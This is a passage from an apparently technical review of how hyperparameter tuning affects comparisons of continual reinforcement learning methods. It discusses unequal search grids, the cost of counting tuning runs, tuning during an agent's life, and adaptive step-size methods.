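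Mohamed and colleagues say they report results after tuning "when appropriate". They ran the continual-learning methods with standard hyperparameters, in an easier version of the game with more food. PPO began to decline before 100 million frames, but not when they added Shrink and Perturb, ReDo or continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing little-used units. Because the team did not tune these methods, a larger search can't explain their advantage, and tuning might have increased it. However, the methods' scores varied widely across the ten runs, and the team did not check whether loss of plasticity caused PPO's decline.

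### Tuning the mitigation but not the step size

Some comparisons tune only the hyperparameters that a mitigation adds. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) tested PPO-based methods on five small grid-world tasks, each of which the agent encountered twice. Its proposed method, TeLAPA, stores many different policies for each task and starts the next task from a policy that adapts well in a short trial. Lillo and Cheney tried 28 settings of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, 30 of Shrink and Perturb, and 8 of L2 towards initial weights. None of these grids included PPO's step size or entropy coefficient.

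Comparing all the methods at one PPO step size can favour whichever method it suits best, especially since penalties that limit weight growth also change the effective step size.

The chosen values also suggest that the grids were too narrow. The weakest available setting was chosen for all three baselines: the smallest penalties for EWC and L2, and a shrink factor of 0.99. Even weaker settings might have worked better. The grid also included shrink factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the only ones in the Forager grid, and both performed worse than 0.99. This supports the suspicion that Forager's version was too strong, though the two studies used different agents and tasks.

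*SingularClip* (2026) takes the opposite approach and deliberately undertunes the new method, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink signals in different directions. A coefficient, c, sets the limits. The paper keeps c the same when it changes how often the agent updates its network, to make the comparison fairer. It notes that with a properly tuned c, the method should never do worse than the baseline, because a very large c turns it back into the baseline.

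Setting λ = 0 likewise switches off L2. If a mitigation's grid includes a value that switches it off, its best tuning score can't be worse than the baseline's, apart from chance. A small gain in the tuning window is therefore weak evidence that the mitigation helps. It can still do worse than the baseline over the rest of the lifetime, because a value that helped during tuning may do harm later.

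Grids can also be unequal when a study mainly sweeps the step size. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the idea behind PT-DQN on simple linear learners. In the prediction tasks, where the learner estimates values without choosing actions, the sweep covered 6 step sizes for the standard method and 36 pairs for the two-part method. The largest step size was 0.03 for the standard method and 0.1 for the fast part of the two-part method. A larger step size may help when the task changes, whether or not the learner has a second part. The control tasks had a fairer range, with a maximum of 0.5 for both methods, but the standard method still had 7 settings and the two-part method had 25.

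### Minibatch size and the number of updates

A hyperparameter that researchers rarely vary can also change how well a continual learner appears to perform. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and several of its variants with two evolutionary methods, which randomly change the weights of many networks and build on the changes that work. It measured learning by the return on each task at the end of training on that task, and forgetting by how much of that return the agent later lost.

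The team tuned every method on versions of the environments without task changes. The PPO variants used PPO's step size and mostly took the values for their additional hyperparameters from the original implementations. The tuning therefore didn't use knowledge of the task changes, but it gave the variants a step size suited to plain PPO in an environment that doesn't change.

PPO splits each batch of experience into minibatches and updates the network once for each. In most environments, Nisioti and colleagues split the batch into 4, 8, 32 or 128 minibatches, so the number of updates varied by a factor of 32 while the step size stayed the same. In seven of nine tests, learning and forgetting rose or fell together by almost the same amount. This trade-off left the team's overall measure, the difference between learning and forgetting, almost unchanged.

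In this invented example, PPO with small minibatches reaches a score of 90 on each task and then forgets 50 points. With large minibatches, it reaches 60 and forgets 20. A competitor reaches 75 and forgets 30.

| | Learning | Forgetting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, small minibatches | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| PPO, large minibatches | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Competitor | 75 | 30 | 45 |

PPO learns more than the competitor with small minibatches and forgets less with large ones, but it scores worse on learning minus forgetting in both cases. Changing the minibatch size could therefore reverse the ranking in a paper that reported only learning or only forgetting. Low forgetting can also be meaningless. With four minibatches, PPO forgot little in one version of Mountain Car because it had learned almost nothing.

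More updates at the same step size can move the weights further, so this experiment partially substitutes for a step-size sweep, which the team did not run for PPO. In a related result, *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports that agents using ordinary Adam collapsed later and built up inactive units more slowly when they collected more experience before each round of updates. Changing the base algorithm's settings can therefore provide some of the benefit of a mitigation.

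A mitigation can also change the number of updates as a side effect. Nisioti and colleagues evaluated a population of up to eight PPO agents that take turns learning and sometimes copy one another. This population had the best difference among the PPO-based methods in 8 of 18 tests. With eight agents, each made an eighth as many updates as a single PPO agent would, and the team found that making fewer updates was the main reason for the advantage.

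Evolution strategies (ES), the evolutionary method that averages the successful changes, most often achieved the best trade-off. But its results depended heavily on the size of its random changes. With changes a tenth as large, it stayed at the score of an untrained network in most tests, and with changes ten times as large, its score collapsed in every test. A researcher who had tried only one of those two sizes could have ranked ES near the bottom.

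The study's test of task length is a useful model for other papers. The study made tasks a quarter as long or twice as long without retuning the methods, and the evolutionary methods kept their advantage on the three control problems tested. That advantage is therefore less likely to depend on tuning for one task length.

### Earlier baselines

The same questions apply to the papers that popularized these mitigations. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues proposed CReLU, an existing activation function, as a remedy for loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues compared continual backpropagation with standard training. If a standard agent had an unsuitable step size, better tuning could have closed part of the gap. This is plausible because performance on later tasks depended heavily on the step size in Dohare and colleagues' image experiments.

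In later comparisons, CReLU still beat DQN in Forager when both were tuned over equal grids, and continual backpropagation avoided PPO's decline in AgarCL without any tuning of its own. But neither comparison swept the standard agent's hyperparameters over a full lifetime. When Mesbahi and colleagues did this in their environments, standard agents performed about as well as the newer ones.

### The comparisons side by side

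The counts below multiply the numbers of values in the published grids.

| Comparison | What researchers varied | Length of tuning runs | Settings per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, switching task, DQN-based | Step size, ε, each method's own values | 1 million of 10 million steps | 15 to 135 |
| Same task, PPO-based | Actor and critic step sizes, entropy coefficient, each method's own values | 1 million of 10 million steps | 27 to 108 |
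| Same paper, different fields of view | Step size, update frequencies, β₂ and Adam's small constant | 10,000 of 500,000 steps | 80 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, mini-games | Step size, type of exploration or entropy coefficient, others | 20 million frames | 64 for DQN, usually 192 for PPO |
| Same paper, full game | Nothing; settings came from a mini-game | None on the full game | 1 |
| Same paper, mitigations | Nothing; standard values | None | 1 |
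| Lillo and Cheney, baselines | Each mitigation's own values | Not listed with the grids | 8 to 30 |
| *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, linear tasks | Step sizes | Not listed with the grids | 5 to 36 |
| Nisioti and colleagues, minibatch test | PPO's minibatch size | Full runs with task changes | 4 |

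## The cost of tuning and agents that tune themselves

Most comparisons treat tuning as preparation, so the experience it uses doesn't count against the algorithm. Some researchers propose counting it. An algorithm that learns slightly faster but requires testing three times as many settings could then rank below a simpler one. Others want the agent to tune itself, so that the experience used for tuning would automatically show up in its results.

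### Counting the tuning runs

In Forager, four of the DQN mitigations were each tuned over 60 settings, with 10 runs per setting and each run lasting 10% of the agent's lifetime. Each sweep therefore took 600 runs, or 60 lifetimes of experience, before the evaluation started. Plain DQN's 15 settings took 15 lifetimes. The final evaluation of each agent took 30.

How much of the sweep to count against the algorithm depends on how many agents will use the result. If the chosen setting goes into 600 identical machines, the sweep adds a tenth of a lifetime of experience per machine. If only one machine will use it, the sweep takes 60 times as much experience as that machine will have in its life. For a machine with a lifetime of one year at a water treatment plant, that is 60 years of operation.

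Someone who needs only one working agent could also use a single run per setting. This would reduce the sweep to six lifetimes, but the standard error of each score would be about 3.2 times as large, so they would pick a poor setting more often.

### Tang and Zhang's lower bound

Tang and Zhang argue in *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms* that tuning inherently requires more data in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In supervised learning, a designer can train a model at every setting on one half of a dataset and compare the models on the other half. Because all the settings share the same data, choosing among M settings requires only about log M times as much data. With k values for each of m hyperparameters, M is kᵐ and log M is m log k, so the data needed grow linearly with m.

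A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, and what it collects depends on its hyperparameter setting. The obvious way to tune is to divide a budget of T episodes equally among M settings, so that each gets T/M. Reaching a given level of performance then takes M times as many episodes as it would if the best setting were known in advance. With three candidate values per hyperparameter, tuning four hyperparameters instead of one multiplies the data needed by 4 in supervised learning and by 27 in reinforcement learning.

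Tang and Zhang prove that no black-box tuner can do much better in the worst case. Such a tuner can run agents and see their scores, but it can't use knowledge of how the algorithm works. By their theorem, it can't guarantee, with probability above one half, a policy as good as the one the best setting would reach in 2T/M episodes.

The proof relies on the observations that agents at different settings can't share data without knowledge of the algorithm, and that a tuner can't safely drop a setting that starts badly, because it may catch up later. For example, suppose 80 settings all look equally bad for 2,000 episodes, after which one becomes excellent and the others never improve. With a budget of 80,000 episodes, a tuner can take only 40 settings as far as episode 2,000, so it has at most an even chance of finding the good one.

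An ordinary grid sweep does need this exponential amount of training, because its designer chose to run every combination. The theorem shows that this much training is unavoidable in the worst case, assuming only that each setting gets better with more experience. But Eimer and colleagues found that average scores mostly rise and fall smoothly as a hyperparameter changes. A poor score at one step size therefore suggests that nearby step sizes will also do poorly, and a tuner can skip some of them. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can also learn from data that agents with other settings collected. Still, some agents improve late and others start well and then collapse, so the warning against dropping settings early is realistic for continual learning.

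Tuning in reinforcement learning differs from tuning in supervised learning in the data it needs, not the computation, since a supervised sweep over 81 settings also trains 81 models. In a simulator, more experience only takes more computing time, so the two fields face much the same problem. The difference matters when experience comes from a real machine.

### When the tuning bill changes the ranking

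Tang and Zhang turn the bound into two scores. Effective sample complexity is the number of settings multiplied by the number of episodes the best setting needs to reach a target. An algorithm with 81 settings that needs 200 episodes scores 16,200, which is worse than the 13,500 scored by one with 27 settings that needs 500 episodes. Effective AUC is the reward from only the first T/M episodes of the learning curve, multiplied by M.

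They applied both scores to three algorithms on five simulated robots, with ten runs of 3 million steps per setting:

| Algorithm | Tuned hyperparameters | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, which has no value network | Actor step size, entropy coefficient | 9 |
| Vanilla PPO | The same, plus critic step size | 27 |
| PPO with generalized advantage estimation (GAE) | The same, plus λ | 81 |

When each algorithm was compared at its best setting, as is usual, PPO with GAE came first, vanilla PPO second and GRPO last. After the adjustment for tuning, vanilla PPO came first by both scores. GRPO was still last despite having the smallest grid of settings, and it never reached the target on two robots.

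This rank reversal between the two versions of PPO reflects the search grids more than the algorithms. PPO with GAE becomes vanilla PPO when λ is 1, so a user can always fix λ at 1 and search 27 settings instead of 81. Effective AUC also mostly rewards fast early learning. With a total budget of 3 million steps, it would be computed from the first 37,000 steps of PPO with GAE and the first 111,000 of vanilla PPO. A larger budget could restore the original order.

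Both scores also penalize an algorithm for the number of settings in its grid, however easy it is to find a good one. An algorithm that works at all 81 settings gets the same penalty as one that works at only one of them, and a designer can reduce the penalty by publishing a smaller grid. The penalty also underestimates the tuning required, because it counts one run per setting instead of ten and assumes that the tuner always recognizes the best setting.

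In a separate test, Tang and Zhang let only some hyperparameters vary between robots and fixed the rest at values that worked well across all five. Tuning more hyperparameters usually made the adjusted scores worse. When they tuned only one, the best choice was λ rather than a step size. But the scores don't count the experience used to find good fixed values, so this test shows how much tuning helps someone who already has good defaults.

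### Tuning during the agent's life

When tuning steps count toward an agent's total, the agent can search for a good setting while it is already at work. Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave SAC and PPO 3 million steps each and let them spend the first 1 or 2 million on tuning. Each setting got a trial of 200,000 steps, after which the agent started again from scratch. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, chose the next setting to try. After 5 or 10 trials, the agent used the best setting it had found for the remaining steps.

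On HalfCheetah, SAC found a better step size than the default within 2 million steps. Each agent tuned itself, so the chosen values differed widely between runs. Tuning five hyperparameters took more trials than tuning only the step size, and it helped slightly on HalfCheetah but clearly hurt performance on Walker2D.

The number of tuned hyperparameters also affected the comparison between algorithms. PPO performed about as well as SAC when both tuned only the step size, but much worse when SAC tuned five hyperparameters and PPO seven. A conventional sweep outside the agent's lifetime would probably have hidden this weakness, and could have favoured PPO because it had more hyperparameters to adjust.

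In a preliminary experiment with a variant of DQN on Mountain Car, finding a good value for one hyperparameter took as few as five trials of 100,000 steps each, even when that hyperparameter was the exploration rate. Tuning several hyperparameters, including the step size, took more than 20 trials, or over 2 million steps. The search covered only step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.001, so it started close to a good value.

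Starting from scratch after every trial discards what the agent has learned, and may not be possible in a real plant. Hakhverdyan therefore also tested agents that keep their networks and replay memory from one trial to the next. Simply carrying everything over failed, because one bad setting could damage the network beyond recovery. The improved version goes back to the earlier network if a trial's score is more than 10% below the last accepted one. With this rule, SAC did about as well as with resets over 3 million steps, while PPO gained little.

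The same method worked for SAC in Flower-picker, a task with no end in which the agent collects flowers and avoids thorns on a small grid. PPO did no better than an agent acting at random. Flowers and thorns kept the same value throughout, so the experiment tests endless learning only with fixed rewards.

The 10% rule could prevent an agent from adapting when its environment changes. Suppose an agent scores 10 in one trial, and then the environment changes so that even perfect behaviour earns only 8. Every later trial falls below the cutoff of 9, so the agent keeps returning to its old network. The published rule also works properly only when scores are positive, because it accepts a score above 0.9 times the last one. After a score of −100, the cutoff would be −90, so the rule would reject an improvement to −95.

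Online tuning therefore replaces some hyperparameters with others: the length of a trial, the share of the agent's lifetime spent on tuning, the range of values to search and the cutoff for going back. Performance seems fairly insensitive to some of these. Trials of 500,000 steps gave results similar to those from trials of 200,000, and stopping the search after 1 or 2 million steps gave qualitatively similar results. Hakhverdyan did not systematically vary the cutoff, which may be the most important of the four in continual learning.

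### Tuning in a model learned from logged data

Many machines already have a controller, often a human operator, and logs of what it did. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, use such logs to build a simulator, which they call a calibration model. They run the whole sweep in the simulator, then deploy an agent with the setting that performed best there in the real environment, where it learns from scratch.

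The simulator has to stay realistic for thousands of steps. Neural networks that predict the next state often drift into impossible states, so the simulator uses stored transitions instead. When the agent takes an action, the simulator finds the three most similar cases in the log and picks one of their outcomes at random, favouring the closest. The agent therefore sees only states that really occurred. If the log contains nothing similar, the episode ends with the lowest return on record, which discourages the agent from entering regions the log doesn't cover.

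The researchers tested this on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and on Puddle World. The agent was a linear learner, not a deep network, and the sweep covered its step size, momentum, exploration temperature and initial weights. With a log of only 5,000 transitions from a near-optimal controller, a sweep in the calibration model selected the same settings as a sweep in the real environment. Simulators based on neural networks were unreliable. Learning a fixed policy directly from the log generally did worse than picking settings at random and letting the agent learn.

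This approach avoids the lower bound because every setting shares the same log. Testing 600 settings takes no more real experience than testing six.

Wang and colleagues also bound how much reward the agent can lose by using the chosen setting instead of the best one. Over T steps, with rewards between 0 and r, the loss is at most

2aT + brT² + a sampling term

where a is the largest error in the simulator's rewards and b measures the largest error in its transition probabilities. The T² makes the guarantee very weak. To promise a loss of at most 1% of the maximum reward over 15,000 steps, b would have to be below 0.0000007, even with perfect rewards and unlimited simulated runs. The sampling term, which shrinks with more runs, should also grow slowly with the number of settings. The proof treats the winner as if someone had fixed it in advance, although it won partly by luck. Still, a sweep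 only needs the simulator to put settings in roughly the right order, which is much easier than predicting their scores.

The simulator has its own hyperparameters, such as the number of similar cases, the distance at which a case stops counting as similar and the return for unknown actions. A designer can't easily tell whether these are set well without testing on the real machine. Wang and colleagues also expect the method to work best for hyperparameters that mainly affect early learning, such as the starting value of a step size that later adapts. This is a serious limit for continual learning, where a constant step size matters for the agent's whole life. An old log also can't include changes that happen after it was recorded.

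### Step sizes that adapt during learning

Another option is to let the learning process adjust the step size itself. Richard Sutton's incremental delta-bar-delta algorithm, or IDBD, has done this for linear learners since 1992. It gives every weight its own step size α and updates it as follows:

β ← β + θ δ x h, with α = e^β

Here δ is the current error, x is the input to that weight, and h is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. α grows when the new change points the same way as the recent ones, because the steps have been too small. It shrinks when the changes keep reversing, because the weight is overshooting or following noise. The designer chooses the meta-step-size θ, which sets how fast the step sizes change.

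*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with Adam and RMSProp on small tracking problems. In one, the learner estimated 20 weights. The correct values of 15 never changed, and every 20 steps one of the other 5 flipped between −1 and +1. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and large ones for those that flipped, and it performed as well as a learner given the best fixed step size for each group. Adam gave all the weights about the same step size and did slightly worse than plain gradient descent.

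In another problem, the task was to track a single value whose drift speed changed every 50,000 steps. The best step size rises with the drift, as in the earlier tracking model, and reaches 0.91 when the drift variance is 9 and the noise variance is 1. IDBD followed the best step size closely as it changed. RMSProp takes smaller steps when errors grow. Errors grew here because the target was moving faster, so RMSProp lowered its step size when it should have raised it.

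IDBD thus does what a continual learner needs, but θ can be harder to set than the step size it replaces. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent stayed the same. Most of this shift occurs because δ and h both grow in proportion to the weights, so weights 100 times larger change β about 10,000 times as fast. IDBD is a special case of *MetaOptimize* (2024), a more general framework for adjusting step sizes and other hyperparameters during learning.

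Two papers from 2026 tested computed step sizes in deep reinforcement learning. Both use no replay memory. They use eligibility traces, a fading memory of past gradients that lets the latest error also correct earlier predictions. In the first, Sharifnassab and colleagues used one setting for each family of benchmarks to test the updates described earlier, which remove a chosen fraction of the error. These settings worked well on most tasks, but many runs were unstable on a task where a simulated finger turns an object. Choosing smaller fractions for that task helped a lot.

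They also removed the automatic rescaling of rewards and compared their agent with StreamAC, an earlier agent of the same type. The scores are average returns:

| | New agent | New agent, raw rewards | StreamAC | StreamAC, raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 5,423 | 4,898 | 558 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 3,986 | 4,830 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,094 | 2,113 | 295 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 5,534 | 4,920 | 1,011 |

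The new agent was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It still depended on rescaled observations, and its score on Humanoid fell to 718 without them. The method also has constants of its own, including a limit on unusually large errors, though removing that limit made little difference.

*On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) shows that the usual way of combining Adam with eligibility traces is flawed because it applies the current step size to old gradients. Each gradient should keep the step size from when it entered the trace. Adam can't be corrected exactly, because its step sizes would have to depend on errors that haven't occurred yet. The paper's optimizer, FSD, avoids this problem by scaling each weight's step by the typical size of the prediction's gradient, which doesn't include the error.

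They used a learning rate of 0.0001 on seven simulated robot tasks and five small Atari-style games, without a systematic sweep. With an actor-critic agent on the robots, FSD beat plain gradient descent and the flawed version of Adam everywhere except Hopper, where it tied with plain gradient descent. Agents with FSD matched or beat PPO on most of the robots but lost to it on Walker2d. In the games, agents with FSD beat DQN on Seaquest but lost to it on Asterix and Breakout.

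One learning rate that works in 12 environments is encouraging, but Elelimy and White leave the sensitivity of the algorithms to future work. A slightly different learning rate might work just as well or fail, and it could change the ranking of the optimizers.

Both methods adjust for the size of the gradients, so that the same setting has roughly the same effect in different networks and tasks. Unlike IDBD, they don't learn from experience that the world has started to change faster and that larger steps would now work better. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest adding such learning to their method. The tests also used environments with fixed rules, so they can't show how well one setting works when the environment changes. A method that adapts only the step size still leaves the designer to choose the exploration rate.

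### The case for and against per-algorithm sweeps

None of these alternatives is ready to replace the sweep, so there is still a good case for tuning each algorithm separately. A sweep shows how well an algorithm can perform. If a new method loses to DQN even after a thorough, full-length search, a poor choice of step size isn't the reason. A comparison at default values can't rule that out, and borrowed defaults can handicap one side, as they did DQN on Lunar Lander. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines fairness as giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which doesn't require identical hyperparameters.

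Simulation is also fast, and no equipment breaks when a setting fails. In Hakhverdyan's experiments, 5 million steps on a simulated robot took about two and a half hours. At that speed, 60 lifetimes of that length would take 150 hours on one machine and less than three hours on 60 machines. If the aim is to find the strongest Go player or the best design for a simulated plant, the tuning runs are part of the work.

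Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, accept this for researchers who want to solve a simulator. They object to it in research that uses a simulator as a stand-in for the real world. A deployed agent has one environment, can't reset or copy it, and is affected by the reward it gains or loses while learning. They therefore list grid search as a method for solving simulators but not for learning in deployment.

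They illustrate the difference between simulation and deployment with an agent that improves and then gets worse. In a simulator, the researcher can save the best policy and count the run as a success, but in deployment the decline is part of the result. Similarly, the published curve from a sweep omits the failed settings, but an agent that tried them on a real system would have performed badly with each one. Hakhverdyan gives the example of an agent that assigns priorities to the users of a computing cluster, where testing a bad step size could disrupt their work for days.

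Hakhverdyan also argues that hidden tuning encourages designers to add hyperparameters, because each one can raise the best score and the extra tuning it requires doesn't show in the results. This is perhaps the strongest argument for reporting the amount of tuning even when the sweep runs in a simulator.

Counting all of the tuning against every agent would go too far, though. Deployed agents usually start with defaults from earlier experiments, and the same experiments may serve thousands of users. The greater difficulty for a continual agent is that earlier sweeps can't have covered the changes it will encounter. If its step size turns out to be wrong after a year, the designer can't rerun that year with a better one.
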